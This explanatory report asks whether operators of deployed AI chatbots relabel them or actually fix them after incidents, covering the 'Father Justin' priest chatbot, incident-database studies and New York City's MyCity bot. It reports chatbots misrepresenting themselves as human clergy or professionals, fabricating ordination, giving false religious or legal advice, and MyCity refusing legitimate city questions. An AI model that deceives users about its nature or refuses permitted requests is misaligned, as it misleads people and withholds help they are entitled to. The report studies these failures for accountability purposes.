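# When a deployed AI system is relabelled instead of fixed

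## What is the difference between relabelling an AI system and fixing it?

Relabelling means changing an AI system's name, disclaimer, stated role or described purpose after an incident. A disclaimer is a notice that a system may be wrong, is not a person, or should not be used for some purpose. A stated role is the job or identity users are told the system has, such as priest, therapist or driver aid. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, can usually change these things quickly without touching the software that produces the answers. It can also change that software, block part of it, or switch the system off. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these steps an operator has taken, since one announcement can cover several. A chatbot that was presented as a Catholic priest for about a day in April 2024 underwent most of them.

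### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched "Father Justin" on its website on 23 April 2024. Users spoke into a microphone to an animated, bearded man in clerical dress, with the Basilica of St Francis of Assisi behind him. His replies came from a large language model, a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a large amount of writing. In its launch announcement, Catholic Answers said it chose a parish priest to suggest answers that were "authoritative yet approachable". Its director of IT, Chris Costello, was confident that users would not mistake the AI for a human being. Its chief operating officer, Jon Sorensen, told the Catholic news site The Pillar, in an interview titled *I just have to take my lumps*, that the project had cost about $10,000 beyond staff time, had been tested for six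 months with thousands of people, and had disclaimers "all over it".

Users soon got the character to act as a priest. When The Pillar's interviewer asked it to hear a confession, it gave a penance and the words of absolution, which a priest uses to forgive sins. Religion Unplugged's *What Happens When An AI Avatar Is Given A Priest's Collar?* printed one such reply, which included "I absolve you of your sins". In its answers to The Pillar, the character had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the Diocese of Assisi. It also approved using Gatorade, a sports drink, to baptise a baby in an emergency, which Catholic teaching does not allow. An OSV News story in the Jesuit magazine America said that Katie Conrad, a professor of English, had reported the character claiming ordination by a living bishop and the power to marry her. PC Gamer's *Catholic 'media ministry' defrocks AWOL AI priest*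 (2024) described another user getting advice on preparing for a wedding to her own brother.

The answers varied, though. When OSV News asked whether the character could forgive sins, the character said yes and referred to the Apostles. When OSV News then asked directly whether it could hear a confession and give absolution, the character apologized and suggested finding a local church. The Lamp's *Electric Priest* describes about two hours of questions on papal heresy, abortion, Freemasons and the assassination theories about John Paul I, with no answer that gave reasonable grounds for complaint.

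Some critics objected to the AI's priestly role and others to its answers. Father Patrick Briscoe complained in Our Sunday Visitor's *The problem with Catholic Answers' 'Father Justin'* (2024) that Catholic Answers had given a robot an image of authority that belongs only to ordained men. Another priest, quoted in Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest 'Father Justin'* (2024), thought a plain search engine would have served better. Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author with a background in programming, blamed poor testing and told OSV News that the developers should have foreseen a request for absolution. Herzfeld, one of the experts in Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley bishop, two Catholic AI experts weigh in on AI evangelization* (2024), doubted that testing could ever be enough. Language models make up answers, or hallucinate, because they work by predicting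 which words are likely to come next.

The operator's explanation dealt mostly with the role. In *Just "Justin" for Now*, Check (2024), the president of Catholic Answers, wrote that many users had criticised the priest character, that it should not distract from the app's purpose, and that a lay character would replace it. He promised separately that staff would keep correcting deficiencies, but named only absolution. Sorensen had also described two jobs, to "fix the holes" and "probably change the character", though he said he did not necessarily share the concerns about the character. In a later interview carried by Franciscan Media, Check called the new name a concession to people who found the priest a distraction, and attributed the criticism to both the character and some of its responses. Catholic Answers' undated page *Artificial Intelligence Justin* gives the same two reasons for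 what it calls a rebranding.

The visible changes took hours. Late in the afternoon of 24 April, the microphone stopped working and the figure looked off-screen. By that night the figure was back, with the same beard and a button-down shirt. It was now called "Justin" and described as a "lay theologian", and later as a "virtual apologist".

### Which answers changed

Several journalists went back to the chatbot after it was renamed. *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers* reports that it had earlier told Al-Sibai its life story as a real priest in Assisi who had felt the calling from a young age. After the change, it said that it had never been a priest, a deacon or a bishop and was "an AI, not a real man". PC Gamer's writer asked the renamed version three of the notorious questions. It sent him to a real priest for confession, told him that the Church opposes marriage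 between siblings, and ruled out baptism with Gatorade. He did not report how many times he asked. The chatbot refused to bless or baptise The Lamp's writer, even after he argued that a lay person may baptise and that it was now a lay person.

Other things did not change. The character still claimed an invented human past, though a different one, and said that as a lay theologian it had "dedicated my life" to studying the faith. It had also admitted to being a machine before the relabelling. While still in clerical dress, it told OSV News that "as an AI" it could not connect a user with a local church. In May an atheist blogger, writing in Freethought Blogs' *Let's chat with Justin, the Catholic apologist AI* (2024), got answers from Justin that he considered contradictory. Justin said that the Church's moral teaching had never changed. It also said that the harm from the Doctrine of Discovery,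 a set of fifteenth-century papal bulls that gave Christian explorers a right to claim lands, had been morally wrong, but that the Church's disavowal of the doctrine was not a change in its teaching. A Catholic apologist might defend all three answers, and the blogger had no earlier answers from Father Justin to compare them with, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the new name.

It is also unclear why the other answers changed. In the blog post *AI*, Wykes (2025), a member of a Catholic religious order, says the developers patched the absolution and Gatorade answers before changing the character. He was writing a year later and at second hand. OSV News got a refusal from the character while it was still "Father", which fits his account but also fits ordinary variation between conversations. If Wykes is right, the Gatorade answer improved because somebody corrected it, and it would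 have improved just as much if the chatbot had still been presented as a priest.

### The same-input test

Fixing an AI system, unlike relabelling it, changes its output for the input that exposed the fault. You can tell which the operator has done by giving the system the same message again and comparing the new output with the original.

| Response | What the operator does | What the same input now gets | Father Justin |
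|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Changes the name, disclaimer, stated role or described purpose | The same output | "Father" and the clerical dress disappear |
| Behaviour change | Changes the model, its instructions or its sources | A different output | The Gatorade question gets a no |
| Restriction | Blocks a feature, topic or group of users and leaves the rest alone | A block where the restriction applies, the old output elsewhere | None announced |
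| Withdrawal | Takes the system or feature out of service | Nothing | The microphone goes dead for a few hours |

An operator can both relabel a system and fix it, as Catholic Answers did. Remediation is the wider term for everything an organisation does after an incident to correct the fault or limit the harm, including apologies and refunds. The test needs care with language models, which choose among likely words partly at random. The same question can get different answers even if the system hasn't changed, so a single new answer proves little. A proper retest repeats each input many times.

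The difference is least clear when the operator has written the role into the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's first message. Users normally do not see these instructions, but the model processes them along with everything users type or say. When The Pillar asked whether Father Justin's life story was scripted, Sorensen answered that probably a lot of it was, because a backstory helps to keep a character within bounds. Both the web page and the prompt therefore probably described Father Justin as a priest. Changing the prompt can change the model's answers, but changing the avatar's clothes cannot if the model never receives them as input.

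In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four questions about the source of their expertise. With a neutral system prompt or none, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of responses. With a prompt that made them a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a musician or a small business owner, the average fell to 36.2%, and for the neurosurgeon it was 24.0%. Some models recounted medical school and surgical residencies. In a separate run with the neurosurgeon prompt, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon, which is about as close to a pure change of label as a prompt edit can come, lowered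 the rate to 12.4%. The effect of the sentence about answering honestly varied by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

Assigning a role changes a model's factual knowledge much less. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that telling a model it was an expert lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal description and to 66.3% with a long one. The effect on refusals was larger, with a "safety monitor" role raising the share of attacks that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Such effects can fade within a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona were at first more willing to follow harmful requests than the same models without one, but they moved back towards the ordinary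 level as the dialogue went on, a change that a tester who tries only opening messages will miss.

If Catholic Answers removed the priest from the prompt, that edit alone could plausibly have ended the system's claims to be ordained and much of its readiness to give absolution. The edit is less likely to explain any change in the Gatorade answer, which depends on the information the model has about baptism. Such an edit both relabels the system and changes its behaviour, and only a retest can show which answers it affected.

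Disclaimers raise a similar difficulty because they can appear outside the model's output or within it. Catholic Answers' *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin*, the page where users request an access code, describes the app as "for educational and entertainment purposes only" and as "a fancy search engine". This notice is a label, because a user who reads it and then asks about Gatorade gets the same answer the model would have generated without it. A model can also include the notice in its reply. The output then differs, so on a literal reading the system has passed the test. But if the reply opens with a reminder that it comes from an AI and then recommends the Gatorade, the fault remains. The comparison therefore has to concern the part of the output that was wrong. Diep's scoring shows how easily a model can add a disclosure without changing the rest of its reply, since a response counted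 as disclosing its AI nature even if the rest of it stayed in character.

A filter is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. It changes what the user sees but leaves the model itself unchanged. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists output filtering separately from attempts to remove a capability by further training. Even that training may only steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. The framework's other measures include full shutdown and limits on who may use a model, how often and for what, but not a new name or a new warning.

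Filtering counts here as restriction. The same-input test applies to the whole system as users meet it, so a filter passes the test for every message it catches, but a reworded message is a new input that has to be tested separately. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, attackers get round a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them, and the company withdraws the model. Companies have withdrawn real products quickly when little depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days over hallucinations. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may hesitate longer once many other products rely on a model.

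### Faults of label and faults of behaviour

Whether a new label is enough depends on what was wrong. If a system misrepresents what it is, who stands behind it or what it can do, it has a label fault, and a truthful label can be the whole remedy. Father Briscoe's complaint was about a fault of this kind. Better answers would not have resolved it, because a priest avatar with flawless theology would still have been a program presented as a priest. Removing the avatar's Roman collar did resolve it, and Catholic Answers was right to do that, whatever else it did.

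A behaviour fault is an output that would be false or harmful whatever the system was called, and renaming the system does not remove the cause. The Gatorade answer is an example. The advice is equally bad from a priest, a lay theologian or a search engine, and a parent could have acted on it without a priest present, because Catholic teaching allows a lay person to baptise in an emergency.

Offering absolution is partly a problem with the label and partly a problem with the system's behaviour. The system's claim to forgive sins depended on its false role as a priest, so removing the role removes the basis for the claim. But the model generated the words of absolution, and an operator that has changed only the web page has no grounds for thinking the model will stop producing them. A replacement label can also be faulty. "Virtual apologist" is more accurate than "lay theologian", which is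 humbler than "Father" but still names a human vocation and came with a human biography.

Brief accounts of an incident tend to blur this difference. One example is *Incident 722* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and failures compiled mostly from news articles. The entry is based on one article, Al-Sibai's, and mentions the false claim to be clergy, the offer of sacraments and the "controversial advice". It describes the response as a rebranding to correct the misrepresentation. Rebranding is enough to correct the false claim, but the entry doesn't report whether the advice changed.

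### Trust and reliance

The same-input test evaluates the system. A label can affect only the user, so judging it takes different measures. Trust is a user's belief that the system is competent or honest, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as accepting an answer without checking it. The two can differ, since a person may doubt a chatbot but follow it anyway because checking is a nuisance, or think highly of it and still look everything up. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, while appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

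A fall in trust after a new warning may not mean that the warning worked, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 90% of the answers without being able to tell good from bad. The user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and rejects 2 wrong ones, which makes 74 appropriate decisions. A stern disclaimer then lowers acceptance to 60% for right and wrong answers alike. Overreliance drops from 18 wrong answers to 12, but the user now accepts only 48 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, so the number of appropriate decisions falls from 74 to 56.

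In general, if a system is right with probability *p* and the user accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, the share of appropriate decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). When the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, *a* equals *b* and the expression becomes (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1). For any system that is right more than half the time, this falls as acceptance falls. Making users more suspicious of every answer can still be worthwhile if errors do enough harm. The disclaimer in the example led the user to reject 6 more wrong answers but also 24 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of discarding a right one. That may be true for drug doses but is doubtful for restaurant hours. A warning that helped the user tell right answers from wrong ones would do better. If the user accepted 90% of right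 answers and 40% of wrong ones, appropriate decisions would rise to 84 out of 100.

Check wrote that the priest was there to convey "knowledge and authority". Removing him may well have made people trust the chatbot less, but that would apply to all its answers, including the many sound ones that The Lamp's writer received. Only users who then checked the answer about baptism would have been safer. The journalists who returned to Justin tested the chatbot but did not measure what its users believed or did.

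## How often do organisations relabel instead of fixing?

There is no published rate of relabelling. Several research teams have sorted the responses to hundreds or thousands of AI incidents, but none appears to have counted separately the cases where an operator changed the label and left the answers alone. Their figures show how often news articles mention a warning, a restriction or an investigation, which puts a loose upper limit on one kind of relabelling.

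### The incident databases

Most of this research draws on three public collections, all of which rely mainly on news reports. Members of the public send reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors review them. Volunteers maintain a similar repository called AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

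The best-known ways of sorting entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) cover the failure but not the remedy. This may be because McGregor, who started the database, modelled it on aviation, where shared records of accidents help the whole industry avoid repeating them. The AIID's *GMF* taxonomy covers a system's goals, its methods and the likely technical causes of its failure. *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, also from the AIID, describes a tool that uses a language model to code each incident's harms, risk domain, cause and severity.

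Researchers who studied remedies grouped them in other ways. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) recorded the actions that followed 1,060 AIAAIC incidents and who took them. It used 200 of those incidents and theories of justice to develop a list of types of repair. It selected the 200 deliberately rather than at random, so they do not show how common each type of repair is among AI incidents in general. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found few corrective measures and too little reporting by developers.

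*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) comes closest to separating fixing from relabelling. It distinguishes system-side responses, which make errors rarer, from user-side responses such as disclaimers and interface labels, which help people notice errors. However, it covers how people use AI advisors, not how often organisations choose each kind of response.

### 9,705 entries and 32 types of response

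The largest count is in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which uses 9,705 entries from the three databases, with one news article for each. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, read every article and listed any steps taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then gave each remaining list up to five labels from a set of 32 response types. A formatting error removed nine records, which left 6,893.

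| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
| Entries with no response found | 64 (5%) | 260 (18%) | 2,479 (35%) |
| Records classified | 1,127 | 1,218 | 4,548 |
| Transparency and accountability, share of all labels | 29.7% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| Denial, share of all labels | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Incident investigation, share of records | 42.8% | 32.8% | 30.1% |

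The model returned "No mitigation taken" both when an article described an incident but no response and when it did not describe an AI incident at all, so the 2,803 entries with that label are not a count of operators that did nothing. The label's share of entries ranges from 5% in AIID to 35% in the OECD monitor, and a gap that wide probably has more to do with how each database collects articles than with how companies behave.

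Restrictions appear in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified records, depending on the database. That category includes taking a whole service offline, so it combines what this report calls restriction and withdrawal. Denial, which covers rejecting responsibility or disputing the harm, appears in 3.3% to 4.4% of records. Investigation is the most common response type in all three databases, and a company that is investigating may go on to change the label, the behaviour or nothing.

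The transparency figures are a poor measure of relabelling, even though a disclaimer is a kind of transparency. They are shares of labels rather than records, and an average record has between three and four labels. In AIID, more than half of the transparency labels are for reporting the incident or for training and supporting people, neither of which relabels the product.

New disclaimers are most likely to fall under the type Risk Disclosure. This type is not among the three most frequent in AIID, and the third most frequent has 347 records, so Risk Disclosure can appear in at most 31% of AIID records. By the same reasoning, it can appear in at most 21% of records in AIAAIC and 24% in the OECD monitor. These percentages are upper limits on the share of articles that mention a disclosed risk, regardless of who disclosed it or what else the operator did.

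### Where a relabelling would end up

Relabelling could fall under several of the 32 types. The model was given only the names of the types, not their definitions, so its choices depended on the wording of the names. The table lists the types most likely to cover relabelling, followed by two that would normally describe a change in behaviour. As a check, two people labelled a sample of 300 records. The last column shows how many records both people assigned to each type, out of those that at least one of them did.

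| Response type | What it could contain | Both annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Disclosure | A new disclaimer or warning | 42 of 60 |
| System Documentation | A new description of what the system is for | 9 of 19 |
| Usage & Access Limitations | A "not for medical use" rule that nothing enforces | 31 of 56 |
| Content Safety Controls | A notice that marks content as AI-generated, but also a filter | 49 of 79 |
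| Denial & Defensive-Based Actions | A claim that nobody should have used the system for that purpose | 20 of 42 |
| Model Alignment | Training that changes the answers | 12 of 19 |
| Model Safety Engineering | Technical safeguards in the model | 22 of 35 |

A name change fits none of the types well. The model might have put it under the broad category Incident Response & Recovery, or under "Other", which was the only label given to 67 records.

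Comparing the total for Risk Disclosure with the totals for the technical types does not show how often operators relabelled instead of fixing, because one record can have both kinds of label. Suppose that 30 out of 100 records mention a new warning and 30 mention a technical change. If they are the same 30 records, no operator relabelled instead of fixing, but if they are different records, 30 operators may have done so. Telling these cases apart requires counting the records that mention a warning but no technical change, and even that count could be wrong where the articles leave out a warning or a technical change.

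Popchanovska and colleagues separate constructive responses from "institutional posturing and contestation", but the posturing group contains only denial. Disclaimers therefore count as constructive risk controls, even if the system goes on giving the same bad answers. For example, when the technology site CNET put a warning on its error-prone AI-written articles, the team listed the warning under "longer-term change", a heading that also covers technical repairs. The posturing group has roughly 1% of the labels, but this figure doesn't measure how common cosmetic responses are.

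The two annotators worked independently and did not see the model's choices. The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both sides assigned divided by the number either side assigned. The two annotators shared 931 of 1,417 labels, an index of 0.66, and chose identical sets for only 27% of the records. The model's labels matched each annotator's more closely than the annotators' labels matched each other, with indices of 0.76 and 0.81. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model's differences from the annotators are within the normal range of human disagreement, which is a reasonable argument for trusting the totals for common types.

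The annotators checked the model's list of actions without reading the original article, so they could not notice a step that the model had missed. They also had the same bare list of names as the model. When the team later traced individual cases, it found both wrongly applied and missing labels. A record about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer had received a restriction label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool. Neither of the CNET records had a restriction label, although CNET's parent company had paused its AI-written articles.

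### What operators say for themselves

News coverage mixes the operator's actions with those of courts, police and campaigners. To isolate the operator's side, AIID's editors began in early 2023 to tag official responses, meaning public statements in which an organisation that allegedly built or deployed the system directly acknowledges the incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database as of 10 March 2025, when editors had tagged 163 of its 4,743 reports as responses. These reports belonged to 48 of the 962 incidents, or 5%.

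Only five of the tagged reports met the editors' definition of an official response. Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed a supplier or the user. The developer of a sepsis-prediction algorithm with a high error rate, for instance, pointed out that its customers could adjust the model themselves.

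Richards and colleagues give the number of tagged reports as 163 in most places, but write "5 out of the 64" in one. This report uses 163 because it matches their statements that 3.4% of all reports had the tag and that 97% of the tagged reports failed the definition. With 64 tagged reports, the failure rate would be 92%. The rate is therefore five in 163, or about 3%. Five statements can cover at most five incidents, which is about 0.5% of the database.

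The five include Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, a report from the maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from Gemini. In all of them, the company said it intended to learn and improve. According to Richards and colleagues, none of the companies explained what they were learning or what they would do differently.

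That finding is about official statements and is weaker evidence of whether the systems changed. Microsoft's blog post was vague, but the company had already withdrawn Tay, which is as complete a response as an operator can make. An organisation can also promise detailed repairs and never carry them out. An outsider who coded only official statements would have too little information to classify any of the five cases as a behaviour change, and would be wrong to classify them all as relabelling.

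The response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened a formal investigation within a month of another incident that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on a handful of cases. They also found fewer responses than one might expect when the same organisation had built and deployed the system. Such incidents made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses.

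Popchanovska and colleagues extracted at least one response from 95% of their AIID entries, while Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for 5% of incidents in the same database. Most of the difference probably comes from how each study defines a response, so a response rate for AI incidents means very little unless the study specifies whose responses count. The 95% figure includes lawsuits, arrests, apologies and promises by anybody. The 5% figure depends on a tag that editors introduced only in 2023, for statements by the responsible organisation.

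### Which way the biases push

Engineers usually repair a model without telling the press, so Popchanovska and colleagues expect model updates and alignment work to be under-represented. Anyone who opens the product, however, can see a new name or warning. This makes relabelling look more common than it is, possibly by a lot. Suppose that after 100 incidents, 20 operators only relabel and 80 fix the behaviour. If the press reports half of the relabellings but a tenth of the fixes, readers will learn of 10 relabellings and 8 fixes, and would put the relabelling rate at 56% instead of 20%.

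Unchecked promises of fixes, by contrast, make relabelling look rarer than it is. Journalists tend to describe planned and finished fixes in the same language, and the classifier put both in the same category. An operator that adds a disclaimer, announces "improvements" and then does nothing more therefore counts as having changed both label and behaviour.

Reporters have little to write about when a company ignores an incident or quietly adds a sentence to its terms of use. News-based data therefore overstate how often operators respond at all, and they miss the least conspicuous relabellings. Lawsuits and fines make news more easily. Since the classifier could assign at most five labels to a record, it may have left out a small change of wording when the record also described a lot of legal action.

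Some records overstate disclosure. One OECD entry about online scams produced eight items, six of which were tips for the public, such as checking a website's address. A classifier could easily label these tips as risk disclosure, although the article did not present them as any organisation's response to the incident.

The way incidents are selected also affects the estimate. Richards and colleagues note that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that nearly all AIID reports are in English, and that a few prolific submitters supplied a large share of them. A chatbot priest that offers absolution is more newsworthy than an office assistant that gets a date wrong. If journalists favour incidents in which the system's role itself caused offence, the databases will contain disproportionately many cases where relabelling was the obvious response, and in some of those it will also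 have been the correct one.

Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so the published figures can't be corrected for them. It is also unclear whether the figures are too high or too low overall. That depends largely on whether unreported fixes outnumber unkept promises, and a news article written in the week of the incident can seldom show either.

### A coding scheme that would give the missing rate

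A usable count would start with a random sample of incidents, with duplicates removed. The same event often appears in more than one collection. Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a passenger the wrong refund rule, is in all three. For each incident, two coders working separately would answer five questions:

1. Was there an identifiable operator that could have changed the system? If not, the incident leaves the sample. Richards and colleagues found neither a known developer nor a known deployer in 9.4% of AIID incidents, most of which involved deepfakes, and an anonymous forger has no product page to reword.
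2. Did the fault lie in the label, in the behaviour or in both?
3. Did the operator change the label? Saved copies of the product page from before and after the incident can settle this.
4. Does the faulty output remain? Only a retest or equally direct evidence counts as an answer. Coders note an announced fix separately.
5. Did the operator restrict the system or withdraw it?

The third question covers user-side responses, and the last two cover system-side ones. Coders may answer "unknown" to any of the three. An incident counts as relabelling instead of fixing if the fault was at least partly in the behaviour, the label changed, the faulty output remains, and the operator neither restricted nor withdrew the system. Coders should answer the questions as of a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after the first report, because an operator may add a warning first and finish the repair the following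 month.

The ten incidents below are invented. They show how much the result depends on the unknowns.

| | Fault | Label change | Faulty output on retest | Restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health chatbot gives a dangerous dose | New disclaimer | Remains | No |
| 2 | Bank chatbot invents a fee | Now called a "beta" | Remains | No |
| 3 | Tutoring program teaches a false formula | New disclaimer | Unknown, fix announced | No |
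| 4 | Companion app sends crude replies to children | New age notice | Unknown | No |
| 5 | Legal assistant cites cases that do not exist | New disclaimer | Unknown, fix announced | No |
| 6 | Image generator makes racist pictures | No | No retest possible | Withdrawal |
| 7 | Search tool recommends a poisonous mushroom | No | Gone | No |
| 8 | Hiring tool marks down women | New description | Gone | No |
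| 9 | News app writes a false headline | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 10 | Product page presents a chatbot as a nurse | Page now says it is a program | No fault in the answers | No |

The fault in incident 10 was in the label itself, and the new label repaired it, so it does not count as relabelling instead of fixing. Of the other nine incidents, coders can confirm that the operator only relabelled in incidents 1 and 2, and that it did more than relabel in incidents 6, 7 and 8. The remaining four are uncertain.

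| Treatment of the evidence | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every known label change, including incidents 8 and 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Assume that every uncertain case was relabelling only | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Assume this only where a label change is known | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Leave out the uncertain cases | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Believe the announced fixes and leave out the other uncertain cases | 2 of 7 | 29% |
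| Assume that every uncertain case was a fix | 2 of 9 | 22% |

The same ten incidents can be reported as a rate of 70% or 22%. The 70% figure is wrong because it includes one operator that also fixed the behaviour and another that had no behaviour to fix. The other figures differ only in the assumptions made about the missing evidence. Leaving out the uncertain cases is safe only if they resemble the others, and they may not, because operators that have fixed nothing have a reason to avoid giving details.

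Of the nine incidents that involve a behaviour fault, two are confirmed cases of relabelling only and four are uncertain, so the true share of relabelling only is between 22% and 67%. Operators are known to have changed the label in six of the nine incidents. In two to five of those six (33% to 83%), they did nothing else.

A larger sample would not narrow these ranges by itself. With 200 incidents and a true rate near 30%, sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way, but the gap caused by uncertain cases would still be 44 points if their proportion stayed the same. Retesting can narrow the ranges, though. If coders retested incidents 3, 4 and 5 and found the faulty output in 3 and 4 but not in 5, they would have four confirmed cases and one uncertain case, and the range would shrink to between 44% and 56%.

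## What changed, and what kept failing, in documented cases?

Journalists, auditors and researchers have followed a few AI incidents for long enough to show what the operator changed and what kept failing. The six main cases below come from that group. They don't show how often relabelling happens, since incidents with a long public record are probably unusual in other ways too. In four of them, the operator added or changed a notice. Of the other two operators, OpenAI restored an earlier version of a model, and a toilet paper company switched off its support agent.

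### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and the city promised in its announcement that it would provide "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". On 29 March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that businesses following its answers would break the law. It told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse to accept cash. It also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances.

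The page already had a warning that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", and the city first responded by pointing to its warnings. Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, said in a statement carried by Engadget (2024) that the site clearly marked the chatbot as a pilot beta product (a test version) and that disclaimers encouraged users to double-check its responses.

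Within days the city strengthened the notice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* compares the two versions. The new one called the bot "a beta product" more prominently, warned of "inaccurate or incomplete" responses, and told users not to rely on them as legal or professional advice. Its instructions to users were firmer, but it described the risks more mildly because it did not mention harm or bias. An Associated Press story from 4 April, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), still quoted the older warning, so the site may have shown both for a while.

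Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. At a press conference on 2 April, he said that his staff was handling the whole investigation and would fix the problems. That day, The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes, although the new notice on the page said it was not. Either the model never received the notice as input or it answered yes despite it.

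The Markup also repeated a question that a tenant lawyer had posted online, about whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. The bot had given the lawyer a flat no. The reporters entered the same words twice and got two answers, both very different from the one the lawyer received. One said the bot was "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", which the reporters had not seen in its earlier answers. They suspected that the city was changing the system. The new phrase supports that, but two repeats are too few to rule out ordinary variation.

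Other answers were still wrong. Offenhartz reported that on 3 April the chatbot suggested an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also approved serving cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and informed its customers. These answers show that the same kind of fault remained after the notice changed, but because the questions were new, they don't show whether the city had corrected the answers about tips and cash. Microsoft said at the time that it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate.

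The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and appeared to restrict the kinds of question it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025, however, the city widened the chatbot's scope by adding material from 311, its general information service, while still calling the chatbot a beta.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025, found that the chatbot was now failing in a different way, often refusing questions that it should have answered. When asked about rubbish collection schedules, business licences or cash assistance, it replied that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics", although all three fall within that scope. The technology office had itself reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have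 answered and found that it had not answered 23, including one about who the mayor was.

The auditors then ran their own tests. The bot refused to answer a question about business waste the first time, but answered it in detail the second. Small differences in wording also changed its answers. It gave nothing useful to a user looking for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed answer about a "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could be worse for people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

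The two sides disagreed about how often the chatbot failed:

| Measure | Technology office | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% every week | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of ratings |
| Inconsistent answers | None in the August 2025 report | Found in the auditors' own tests |

The accuracy figures differ because the office left some questions out of its total. When every question is counted, roughly 7 to 15 in every 100 did not get an answer that the office itself rated as accurate. The feedback figures probably come from much the same data. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer gave it a thumbs down. That is 71% of the people who gave ratings but only about 2% of the questions. Neither percentage is an error rate. The office's method counts everyone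 who gave no rating as satisfied, while the comptroller's relies on 70 volunteers who may have been more annoyed than most.

The audit also doesn't show whether the original fault persisted. Its examples concern rubbish and summer camps rather than tips and vouchers, so the city may have stopped the unlawful advice, perhaps partly by making the bot refuse more often. If so, the restriction worked but also blocked many harmless questions.

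Officials told the auditors that they had fixed some issues and added a disclaimer about beta testing to the site, and that they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta. A beta label normally suggests that a finished version is coming, but after two years this one had become a permanent label for an unreliable service. The auditors recommended structured testing for flaws. The office replied that it already did this, but the only record it supplied was a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

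The chatbot's end had more to do with money and a change of mayor. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, Adams's successor, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving in a city with a $12 billion budget gap. Mamdani's spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the reporting on the bot and suggested cutting it. By 4 February, 22 months after the first reports, the city had taken it down and left a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended".

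### Apple's summaries of news alerts

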